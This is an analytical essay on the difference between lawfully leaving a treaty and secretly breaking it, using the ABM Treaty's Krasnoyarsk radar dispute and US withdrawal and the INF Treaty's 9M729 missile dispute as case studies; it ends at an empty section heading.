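# Lawful Treaty Withdrawal and Covert Violation as Evidence of a State's Reliability

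## What is the difference between leaving a treaty and secretly breaking it?

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A government that no longer wants to follow one can leave openly, if the treaty allows withdrawal, or remain a party and secretly break the terms. The United States has openly left two nuclear arms control treaties, giving six months' notice each time. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, in 2002, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, in 2019. The United States and NATO accuse Russia of breaking the INF Treaty by secretly building and fielding a banned missile, the 9M729. Russia denies this and accuses the United States of violations of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal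 from the INF Treaty*.

Observers disagree about whether a state that openly leaves a treaty is a worse partner than one that secretly breaks it. In *Exiting Treaties*, law professor Helfer (2005) cites legal scholars who deplored even lawful exit as "a mask for anarchy", but is more forgiving because a state that announces its departure could often have cheated quietly instead. The disagreement matters for any new agreement that lets its parties leave, as drafts of international agreements on AI do.

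### The rules for leaving

Most of the relevant law is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 treaty about how treaties work. The United States signed it, but the Senate never approved ratification. Still, according to NOAA, the US oceans agency, the US government generally accepts the convention as an authoritative restatement of customary law (the rules that bind states through their settled practice).

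Under Article 26 of the convention, parties have a basic duty to perform a treaty in good faith while it is in force. A state may end its obligations only in a way that the treaty or the convention provides. Article 54 allows a party to leave in conformity with the treaty's own provisions, or at any time if all the parties consent. A treaty's withdrawal clause sets out how and when a party may leave, and every state that ratifies the treaty accepts that the others may use it. A state that follows the clause therefore breaks no promise, at least in law. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that an exit has no effect if it fails to meet the conditions for leaving, and that a state that stops performing anyway is still a party and may be in breach. Article 44 normally requires a state to leave the whole treaty rather than only the parts it dislikes.

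If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that qualifies must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1963 Sir Humphrey Waldock, drafting for the UN's International Law Commission, proposed that certain treaties without a clause, including disarmament treaties, should run indefinitely, while states should be able to leave alliances and trade treaties. The drafters disagreed over his lists and settled on the vaguer test in Article 56 as a compromise. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could leave, and the UN Secretary-General also rejected the withdrawal, on the ground that North Korea needed the consent of every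 other party.

A state can also leave a treaty because another party broke it. Article 60 applies to a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty without legal grounds or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured state may then terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. Suspension means ceasing to perform obligations without leaving the treaty, and while it lasts both sides must avoid acts that would obstruct a return to performance. In a treaty with many parties, the others must agree unanimously to terminate it or to exclude the violator. However, a state specially affected by the breach may act alone to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and any party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a breach of a disarmament treaty might.

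Under Article 60, a breach does not end a treaty by itself, so a state that secretly violates one remains a party until the others act. Under Article 45, an injured state can lose its right to invoke the breach, but only if it carries on as though the treaty were in good order after learning the facts.

It is much harder for a state to justify withdrawal by citing changed circumstances. Under Article 62, the parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. It must also notify the other parties of its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

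Leaving a treaty ends a state's duty to perform it in the future, but under Article 70, rights, obligations and legal situations that arose while the treaty was in force survive. Helfer concludes in *Exiting Treaties* that exit does not excuse violations that took place before it took effect. A state that cheats for five years and then sends a valid notice of withdrawal is still responsible for the violations of those five years. The treaty also still binds the state during the notice period, the time between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect, so a forbidden test in the third month of that period is a violation.

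Under Article 68, a state may also revoke its notice of withdrawal before the notice takes effect. Helfer recounts that the United States did this with the Warsaw Convention on air travel. It filed a notice to force a change in the rules on airline liability, then withdrew the notice after getting the change. A state can use an announced exit to bargain, but it can hardly bargain with a violation it is trying to hide.

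### What a leaver gives up and a violator keeps

Helfer argues that leaving a treaty and breaching it put a state in quite different positions, though much of the political science he reviews calls both "defection". A state that leaves loses its seat at the treaty's meetings, its part in settling disputes and its access to monitoring and information-sharing. It also frees its partners from their obligations towards it. If a treaty has only two parties, one side's exit ends it.

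In a covert violation, a state breaches the treaty while remaining a party and hides or denies the conduct, so all of this stays in place. The violator keeps its vote and its inspectors, and it still benefits from the restraint of partners who believe the bargain holds. Helfer asks why a government would ever leave publicly if it could cheat secretly with little risk of discovery. Part of his answer is that a state that leaves properly does not have to defend its later conduct before the treaty's tribunal, and the remaining parties cannot respond with breaches of their own, because there has been no breach. A violator that is discovered may face both.

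Many breaches are not secret. Some come from inattention or lack of money, and others are what Helfer calls "noisy" breaches, in which a state openly violates a treaty to press for changing it. In arms control, secrecy is often a further offence. Article XII of the INF Treaty, in the text at the Reagan Library (1987), bans concealment that impedes the other side's "national technical means" of verification, which in practice are satellites and other remote sensors. It makes an exception for ordinary cover during training and maintenance. The ABM Treaty (1972) has a similar ban. A party that hides a prohibited missile from satellites therefore breaks the treaty both by having the missile and by hiding it.

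### How a supreme-interests clause works

The ABM and INF treaties have nearly identical withdrawal clauses, both in Article XV, which lawyers call supreme-interests clauses. Both treaties were of unlimited duration, so this clause was the only way out that either text provided.

Each party has the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". The act is unilateral, and the other side's consent is irrelevant.

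A state may withdraw under a supreme-interests clause "if it decides" that the conditions exist. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor whom Helfer quotes, observed in 1972 that every condition in the clause comes down to "the unilateral decision of the withdrawing party". *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, a note from the American Society of International Law, read the clause in much the same way shortly before the United States used it, and contrasted it with the general doctrine of changed circumstances. Under that doctrine, set out in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state has to meet a legal test to which others can object, whereas a state that invokes a supreme-interests clause applies the test itself.

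A party that wants to withdraw has to decide that there have been "extraordinary events". Neither treaty lists them, but a party can draw up its own list in advance, as Russia did. In April 2000, its parliament ratified START II, a treaty with the United States on cutting strategic nuclear weapons. The ratification law, as reproduced in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), named an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would entitle Russia to leave START II.

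The events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", so on any honest reading a quarrel over fish or tariffs is no ground for leaving a missile treaty. They must also "have jeopardized its supreme interests", and the present perfect tense seems to require a danger that already exists. But no court or arbitrator had the job of holding a party to that reading. The joint commission each treaty set up was a place for the two governments to talk.

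The remaining conditions are procedural, and they are the only ones an outsider can check. The departing state must give the other party six months' notice and state the events it is citing. In its note withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, the United States cited states and other groups seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, the Arms Control Association reported. Most withdrawal clauses in other fields require no reasons, Helfer found, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control clauses put an explanation on the record, but they don't require the state to prove it or answer objections to it.

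The decision to leave a treaty can rest with very few people. The Congressional Research Service noted that the US president could make the determination needed to withdraw from the INF Treaty and give notice without consulting Congress.

A government complies with a supreme-interests clause if it sends a withdrawal letter, names some events and waits six months, whether its reasons are good or poor. The lawfulness of its exit is therefore weak evidence about its motive. It is better evidence that the state followed a procedure that gave its partner half a year to prepare.

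### How often states leave

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also has a clause of this kind, which North Korea invoked in 1993 and again in 2003, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Some kind of withdrawal clause is common across international law. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) found one in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The usual notice period was twelve or six months. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, cautions that most treaties in the sample are bilateral and suspects, on anecdotal evidence, that the clauses are more common in multilateral ones.

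States do leave treaties. Helfer's 2005 article reports 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Since 1975, a state had left a multilateral treaty once every ten days on average. These exits were concentrated in a small share of treaties. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had ever lost a member this way. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14 percent for those concluded from 1945 to 1949.

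These figures show that exit is a regular part of treaty practice, but they are a poor guide to cases like the ABM Treaty. Partly because the records are less complete, Helfer left out exits from bilateral treaties, which he says are much more numerous. He also counted every exit equally, though many are routine, such as when a foreign ministry ends defunct agreements or a state replaces an old convention with its revised version. There is also no matching count of covert violations. Successful ones are by definition missing from any list, so this kind of data can't show whether states cheat more often than they leave.

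### Three kinds of reliability

People who call a state "reliable" under a treaty may mean that it is likely to stay in the agreement, to comply for as long as it is a party, or to give warning before it stops complying. A lawful exit is direct evidence against the first. A covert violation is direct evidence against the second and third but not the first, because the violator has not left, so a measure that only counts membership would rate it as fully reliable.

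A state that leaves a treaty openly usually gives fair warning, but not always. The United States publicly left a protocol that gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over consular disputes, but it purported to do so with immediate effect, which left the other parties no time to adjust. Helfer lists this in *Terminating Treaties* among exits that lacked the year's notice Article 56 requires.

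A state's chance of leaving a treaty can differ widely from its chance of secretly breaking it. Suppose two states each sign a ten-year cap on missiles with the same neighbour. The first has a 30 percent chance of leaving during the decade, but it always gives six months' notice and keeps to the cap until its exit takes effect. The second is certain to remain a party but has a 30 percent chance of secretly exceeding the cap. The neighbour faces the same 30 percent chance that either cap will fail. It would know six months ahead if the first state was leaving. If the second state cheated, the neighbour would find out only when its intelligence services did, and until then it would go on observing a limit that the other side had dropped.

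## What does the history of the ABM Treaty show?

The ABM Treaty's thirty-year history includes both a covert violation and a lawful withdrawal. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a radar in Siberia, then spent six years denying the violation. The United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice. The treaty survived the Soviet violation because Moscow eventually agreed to tear down the radar, but the American withdrawal ended it.

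### What the treaty limited

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It barred each side from defending its whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles. Each could defend two small areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at either. A later protocol reduced the two areas to one. The treaty also banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

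The two governments promised to leave most of their cities undefended because each side deterred a surprise attack by being able to strike back, and that depended on its surviving missiles getting through. If one side built a national defence, the other would want more missiles to overwhelm it. In the preamble, the two governments called limits on defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

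Moscow came to value the treaty highly in the 1980s, when President Reagan began a large research programme on missile defence. According to the PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, Soviet negotiators offered to cut their offensive weapons if both sides pledged not to withdraw from the treaty for 15 to 20 years, and lowered this to ten years at the 1986 Reykjavik summit. The United States would pledge ten years only if both sides eliminated all their ballistic missiles by the end of that period. Moscow refused, since bombers would then have mattered most and it had no air bases near the United States. The Soviet Union was therefore offering concessions to prevent a US withdrawal fifteen years before Washington used the exit clause.

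American sceptics thought Moscow had good reason to like the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a US think tank critical of the treaty, cites a senior Soviet military official who indicated that the Soviet arsenal had grown considerably larger than it would have without the treaty. It also quotes an analyst who argued that the treaty spared Moscow an expensive contest in a field where the United States led, freeing money for more missiles. If so, the treaty did less to curb the arms race than the two governments promised in its preamble, though it still limited US missile defences, which Moscow feared.

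### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, take years to build. A state planning a forbidden national missile defence would have to start on them early, so the treaty restricted where they could be built. Article VI(b) allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar there could detect an incoming attack but would be badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. An agreed statement attached to the treaty allowed radars that track objects in space to be built anywhere.

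Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the violation to September 1979, when the Soviet government approved a new series of early-warning radars. One, at Yeniseysk, near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, was to watch the north-eastern approaches. Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, notes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that a lawful site would have been somewhere like Norilsk, in the far north, where the weather was brutal and there was no infrastructure to support construction. He quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, who wrote that the defence minister and the General Staff swayed the decision and that cost was the determining factor. The abstract of their own article, *View from Russia* (1993), adds that the leadership "had no idea of the potential repercussions".

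On this account, the Soviet Union broke a central rule of a treaty it valued to save money on construction. Insiders have some interest in giving a harmless explanation, but US intelligence partly supports this one. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report since declassified, assessed the radar as an early-warning station. The radar's antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while those of the radars that managed Moscow's missile defences tilted at 25.

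In public, US officials stressed the more alarming possibility that the radar could direct interceptors in a nationwide defence. Its purpose mattered for judging Soviet intentions but made little legal difference, because Article VI(b) allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, and this one was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border.

An American satellite first detected the station in July 1983. Analysts compared it with similar radars at the same stage and estimated that work had been under way for two to two and a half years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (1985) attributes the late discovery to cloud and the long Arctic night. Even so, this was a long time for such a large site to go undetected, since its antenna building was designed to be 86 metres high.

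The news reached the press within weeks. In the Heritage Foundation paper *Soviet SALT Cheating*, Hamm listed a newspaper column about the radar dated 27 July 1983 and urged the United States to abrogate the treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence. Reagan made the charge formally on 23 January 1984, when he reported to Congress his administration's finding that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984).

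### Six years of denial

The radar was too large to hide, so Moscow deceived Washington about its purpose. It said the radar was for tracking satellites, which would have brought it under the exception. Podvig notes that this was partly true, because the radar would certainly have tracked objects in space as well. But it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala, so he concludes that it should have counted as an early-warning radar.

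Some outsiders gave Moscow the benefit of the doubt. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists called the Krasnoyarsk radar a single vulnerable radar "of disputable purpose" and thought the dispute depended on how one interpreted Soviet intent. Three years later the Soviets let US congressmen see the site. They found it shoddily built and unlikely ever to serve a missile defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*. The State Department replied that the visit changed nothing.

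The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev had already written, in a note of 24 December 1986 published by the National Security Archive, that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward over Soviet territory. He also recorded that Moscow had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about space tracking.

Senior Soviet officials kept seeking a trade. In November 1987 six of them, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a paper that the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* reproduces in translation. They countered that the United States had broken the treaty with new phased-array radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, both outside its national territory. The United States replied that it was modernising existing stations. Article VI(b) covers radars deployed "in the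 future", which gives that reply some support, though the support is weaker when a much more capable type of radar replaces an old one.

As a last resort, the six were willing to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries gave up their right to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* recounts that in 1988 a Foreign Ministry official, Viktor Karpov, publicly offered much the same deal while still denying any violation. Moscow was asking Washington to give up its lawful right to leave in exchange for an end to a Soviet breach. The United States refused. If it had accepted, the pledge would have expired in about 1998, three years before President Bush gave notice of withdrawal.

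Washington could have declared a material breach and suspended or ended the treaty. A memo to Reagan in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* reported that his advisers were split. In August 1988, the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* warned that it would have to consider such a declaration, and ruled out new agreements on long-range offensive weapons or on defence and space while the radar stood. The penalty had limits, since Reagan had already signed the INF Treaty with Moscow in December 1987 with the radar still standing.

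Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state in September 1989 that the Soviet Union would dismantle the station. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that a building "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders about the radar. That may explain some of the delay, but Katayev had written his note almost three years earlier. The promise to dismantle the station was unconditional, and US officials saw evidence that work had begun in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

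| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction to detection (the detection lag) | about January–July 1981 to July 1983 | 2 to 2½ years |
| Detection to formal public charge | July 1983 to 23 January 1984 | about 6 months |
| Public charge to public admission | 23 January 1984 to 23 October 1989 | 5 years 9 months |
| Public admission to signs of dismantling | 23 October 1989 to May 1990 | about 7 months |

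The United States was therefore unaware of the radar for about two years and in dispute with Moscow over it for about six. Neither period did it much military harm. The radar never operated, and in 1983 it was still some years from completion, so Washington had time to respond. In 1985 the director of the US arms control agency, Kenneth Adelman, said that "our security has not yet suffered" from any Soviet violation. The harm was mainly to confidence. Reagan told Congress in 1984 that Soviet violations raised doubts about Moscow as a negotiating partner, and his administration argued that known violations made people suspect others they had not found.

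The episode also makes it harder to treat a state as having one fixed character. Brezhnev's government chose the radar's site, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted that the radar violated the treaty. Gorbachev wanted a treaty cutting long-range weapons, and Krepon argues that the radar was an obstacle to it.

### The American exit

The United States took most of a year to leave the ABM Treaty, and did so openly. The Clinton administration had already tried and failed to negotiate amendments to allow a limited national defence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day the Earth Didn’t Stand Still*. Bush made missile defence a priority in a speech on 1 May 2001, less than four months after taking office. This very likely meant leaving the treaty, according to Rusten's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty* (2010). Bush then discussed the matter with Vladimir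 Putin at a series of meetings, from Ljubljana in June to his Texas ranch in November.

The two governments described these talks differently. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, said they had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way to withdraw together. Putin told the *Financial Times* that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but that the Americans would discuss only how to leave it jointly. Boese's early 2002 report, *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, includes both statements. They are compatible, because Russia got ample warning but little chance to change the outcome.

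Bush reportedly telephoned Putin on 7 December and gave formal notice of withdrawal on the 13th. In the diplomatic note, which the Arms Control Association reprinted, the United States described its relationship with Russia as "cooperative rather than adversarial" and did not accuse Russia of anything. It justified its withdrawal by citing the weapons and missile programmes of third parties, and added that some of these parties were prepared to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States.

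These grounds fit some parts of the withdrawal clause better than others. Foreign programmes to build long-range missiles clearly relate to the treaty's subject matter, but terrorism fits less well. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush, 2001), the president tied his decision to the attacks of 11 September, but the hijackers had used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped.

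It is harder to call the events "extraordinary", because the note described a trend going back to 1972, and the administration had wanted to be rid of the treaty since January 2001, well before the attacks. The note did not mention North Korea's 1998 launch of a three-stage rocket over Japan, the most striking single event it could have cited.

It is also unclear whether these events had already jeopardised American supreme interests. Putin doubted that terrorists or rogue states had long-range missiles or were ever likely to. Two senior Democratic senators, Carl Levin and Joseph Biden, pointed out that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ranked a long-range missile attack as the "least likely" threat to the country. A government can reasonably prepare for unlikely disasters, and defences take years to build, but both points concern future danger.

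Biden told reporters that he did not think the threats Bush cited met the treaty's standard for withdrawal, but admitted that this would be a "nice legal argument" with little practical effect on the president. The withdrawal was lawful even with a weak justification, and Bush said openly that he wanted to be free to develop defences that the treaty prevented.

The treaty bound the United States until 13 June 2002, and until then Washington held back the work that would most clearly have broken it. Rumsfeld had already announced in October 2001 that the Pentagon was postponing several tests that might have breached the treaty. Contractors had been clearing land at Fort Greely in Alaska, but the military did not break ground for interceptor silos there until 15 June 2002, two days after the withdrawal took effect. The military installed the first interceptor in 2004.

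### Russia's response

Putin replied the same day in a televised statement, which Russia's UN ambassador circulated as an official document (Lavrov, 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative of the Russian*). He acknowledged that the treaty gave each party the right to withdraw in exceptional circumstances and said the decision was "not unexpected", but called it mistaken. He also said "with complete confidence" that it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences, and he asked for a legally binding agreement on deep cuts in offensive weapons.

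Four days later Putin's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, spoke as if leaving a treaty were the same as breaking it. He asked why others should abide by international agreements "if one country does not abide". But the United States was still complying with the treaty and had used a right to withdraw that Putin had just acknowledged.

Earlier in 2001, Russian officials had warned that a US exit could bring down more than 30 other security agreements. When Boese wrote, Russia had announced no other withdrawals, but it did abandon START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. On 14 June 2002, the day after the US exit took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. Its ratification law had tied that treaty to the ABM Treaty two years earlier, so this consequence was direct and predictable.

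START II had still not entered into force when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, argued that Russia's conditions had made its entry into force impossible anyway. The withdrawal ended the stalled START II, and with it the prospect of a ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia began to field a new missile of this kind, the RS-24 Yars, in 2010.

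Bush and Putin also signed a new agreement during the notice period, the Moscow Treaty of 24 May 2002, which committed each side to no more than 1,700 to 2,200 long-range nuclear warheads by the end of 2012. Both presidents had announced such cuts before the withdrawal notice, so the withdrawal did little to bring them about, but it didn't prevent them. The new treaty had no inspection system and relied on that of an older treaty, START. It was also easier to leave, since either side could withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason.

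### What Russia later blamed on the exit

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented new strategic weapons, including a heavy intercontinental missile called Sarmat, a hypersonic glide vehicle called Avangard, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He described them as Russia's answer to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and to the missile defences that followed.

The claim that the American withdrawal led Russia to build these weapons is probably partly true. Weapons that manoeuvre or approach from unexpected directions make most sense against an opponent with defences, and without the treaty Russia could not know how large American defences would become. But the claim came more than sixteen years after Putin had said that the withdrawal posed no threat, and the weapons had other causes. Sarmat was meant to replace an ageing Soviet missile that Russia would have had to retire anyway. Avangard grew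 out of Soviet research from the 1980s, when the treaty was still in force. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors for defending its territory, fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed at a single site, though the treaty forbade both their locations and their purpose.

The US withdrawal ended the treaty's limits and directly caused Russia's formal renunciation of START II. It probably also added to Russian interest in weapons that can get past defences. The evidence does not show that Russia would not have developed the new weapons if the United States had stayed in the treaty. Putin also had a reason to blame Washington for an expensive build-up, just as he had a reason in 2001 to reassure Russians that they were safe.

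The US withdrawal also gave Russia some freedom. In December 2017 it put a new early-warning radar into service at Yeniseysk, in the district where the Soviet Union had begun building a radar that the treaty prohibited.

### Two verdicts on the exit

Supporters of the withdrawal see it as an open step that did little harm. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2012) recalled the dire predictions of 2001 and said that "the sky didn't fall". The host of the Heritage Foundation event *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* credited the decision with significant progress on missile defence. The early evidence mostly supports them. Putin's reaction was mild, the United States and Russia signed a new treaty within six months, and US allies said almost nothing critical in public. However, a European diplomat told Boese that the allies' quiet reflected resignation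 rather than agreement.

Critics of the American withdrawal emphasise what was lost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Seventeen years post-ABM Treaty withdrawal, where are we?* (2019) summed up the results as "Nothing good!" A Russian commentary in POGO's *Withdrawal of United States from ABM Treaty* argued that the old arrangements had favoured the United States, and that by leaving it had "opened a Pandora's Box" and given Russia a chance to regain lost ground. For thirty years Moscow could plan its forces on the assumption that American defences would stay small. It had six months' notice that this would change, which is very little time to design and build new missiles.

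The supporters have the better case on honesty, since Russia always knew whether the United States was still bound by the treaty, while the United States had to discover the Krasnoyarsk radar and then argue about it for six years. On lasting effects, the critics' case is stronger. The Soviet Union could undo its violation by demolishing the radar, and the treaty then lasted another twelve years. Nothing replaced the limits on missile defence after 2002, and their absence could matter more as the technology improves. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a nationwide missile defence that would include interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty would have prohibited.

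## What happened to the INF Treaty?

The United States gave a Russian violation as its main reason for leaving the INF Treaty, whereas its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had little to do with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Washington accused Russia of secretly building a banned cruise missile, pressed Moscow about it for more than five years and then used the INF Treaty's withdrawal clause. Russia has never admitted a violation, but Ukrainian officials have since reported finding pieces of the missile well beyond the range Russia claimed for it.

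### What the treaty banned

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Both countries could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. The Jerusalem Post explained the ban by noting that ground launchers are easier to hide than the warships and warplanes that militaries track.

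Article VII, in the Reagan Library text, defines the range of a new ballistic missile as the longest distance it has flown in a test. The range of a new cruise missile, which flies like a small unmanned aircraft, is the distance it could cover "until fuel exhaustion". A state could break the ban by producing a cruise missile that had never flown 500 kilometres, if its fuel could take it that far.

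The same article made an exception that let each side test a sea-launched or air-launched cruise missile from land, provided that the missile was not "to be used in a ground-based mode". The launcher had to be fixed, serve only for tests, and look different from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

Inspections under the treaty ended in May 2001, thirteen years after it entered into force, and each side then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. Even while inspections continued, inspectors could visit only listed sites.

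### Why Russia might have wanted the missile

Russian leaders had complained about the treaty for years. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, recalled that Sergei Ivanov told him in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave it and deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Putin threatened to leave over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. Moscow and Washington jointly proposed opening the treaty to other countries, but none joined.

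Russia had a grievance and could have withdrawn from the treaty lawfully, but it did not. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia may have hoped to delay an American response while it finished developing its missiles. Withdrawing would have freed the United States to start building the same weapons and put the blame for ending the treaty on Russia.

Analysts disagree about what Russia wanted the missile for. US intelligence believed it was meant to threaten Europe. SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*, from June 2018, described countering missile defence as the most convincing motive, because longer-range missiles could strike NATO's interceptor sites from deep inside Russia. It gave less weight to the threat from Russia's neighbours, since Moscow was on fairly good terms with China, India and Pakistan.

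### The US account of how Russia built it

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a statement Coats gave to reporters in late November 2018, is the fullest public version of the US case. Coats said the Russian design bureau Novator began secret work on the 9M729 missile, probably by the mid-2000s. Novator was also developing permitted cruise missiles that closely resembled it, and Coats thought Russia expected these to provide cover.

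Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres. To an outside observer, this would have looked like a test of a naval or air-launched missile, which the exception allowed. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 kilometres, which would have looked like a test of a permitted short-range missile. By combining the results, Russia could develop a mobile missile of a banned range without ever testing it at that range from a mobile launcher.

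The exception did not cover a missile that Russia meant to use on land, and Article VII measures a cruise missile's range by how far its fuel would take it, not by how far it flies in a test. If Russia fired the same missile from both launchers, as Coats maintained, then both sets of tests broke the treaty, even though they looked lawful. If it fired two different missiles, both sets may have been lawful. The US case depends heavily on the claim that the missile was the same, and Washington has not published the intelligence behind that claim.

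Testing the missile in this way would also have made the violation hard to detect. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States knew of the cruise missile tests in 2008 but had no reason to think the missile was ground-launched until later in the test series. Some members of Congress suspected another reason for the delay, and two senators asked whether the Obama administration had withheld the news to protect New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, while the Senate was considering it. The Congressional Research Service thought a few early launches probably could not have supported a confident finding. This is plausible for the first years, but the administration did not raise the matter with Moscow until May 2013, even though it had briefed Congress in late 2011.

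| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s (probably) | Russia begins developing the 9M729 |
| 2008 | First reported flight tests |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells Congress of its concerns |
| May 2013 | US officials first raise the matter with Russia |
| January 2014 | The United States briefs its NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| By 2015 | Russia completes the flight tests |
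| December 2016 | Russia moves a unit with the missile from the test site to another base |
| November 2017 | The United States publicly names the missile as the 9M729 |
| 4 December 2018 | NATO foreign ministers endorse the US finding |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States suspends its obligations and gives notice; Russia also suspends |
| 2 August 2019 | The US withdrawal takes effect |

In December 2015 Gottemoeller argued that diplomacy was having some effect, because Russia had not yet deployed the missile and knew that others had discovered the programme. Russia deployed it a year later. By February 2017 US officials were reporting two battalions, each with four launchers and about six missiles per launcher, according to *9M729 (SSC-8)*, a profile of the missile by the Washington think tank CSIS. That would be around 48 missiles. By late 2018 Coats spoke of "multiple battalions".

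### Russia's changing answers

At first Russia denied any violation and did not acknowledge that the missile existed. It told the United States that it had investigated the matter and considered the case closed. According to Coats, Russian officials also kept asking for more information to try to learn how the United States had detected the tests.

The State Department said it had given Russia more than enough information to identify the missile, including the internal Russian name of the launcher's chassis, the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. The two sides discussed the dispute in the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for compliance questions, in November 2016 and again in December 2017, but did not resolve it.

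After the United States published the name 9M729, Russia changed its answer, acknowledging the missile but denying that it had a banned range. In November 2018 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, described it as an upgraded missile for the Iskander, a lawful short-range system. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

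In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range. In return, they wanted the United States to show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment.

Russia held its display anyway, on 23 January, for foreign military attachés and the press. It showed the missile's canister and said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than the older 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. US and NATO officials did not attend. They dismissed the event as public relations and argued that no one could judge the missile's range from a canister on display.

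They were right about the canister. A closer inspection of the fuel tank and engine might have been more useful, though Russia could have prepared a special missile for the occasion. Still, it is hard to see why Russia waited so long to acknowledge a missile it said was legal. Armed forces also keep lawful weapons secret, but Russia had five years to offer a private inspection for the sake of a treaty it said it wanted to keep.

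### How strong was the evidence?

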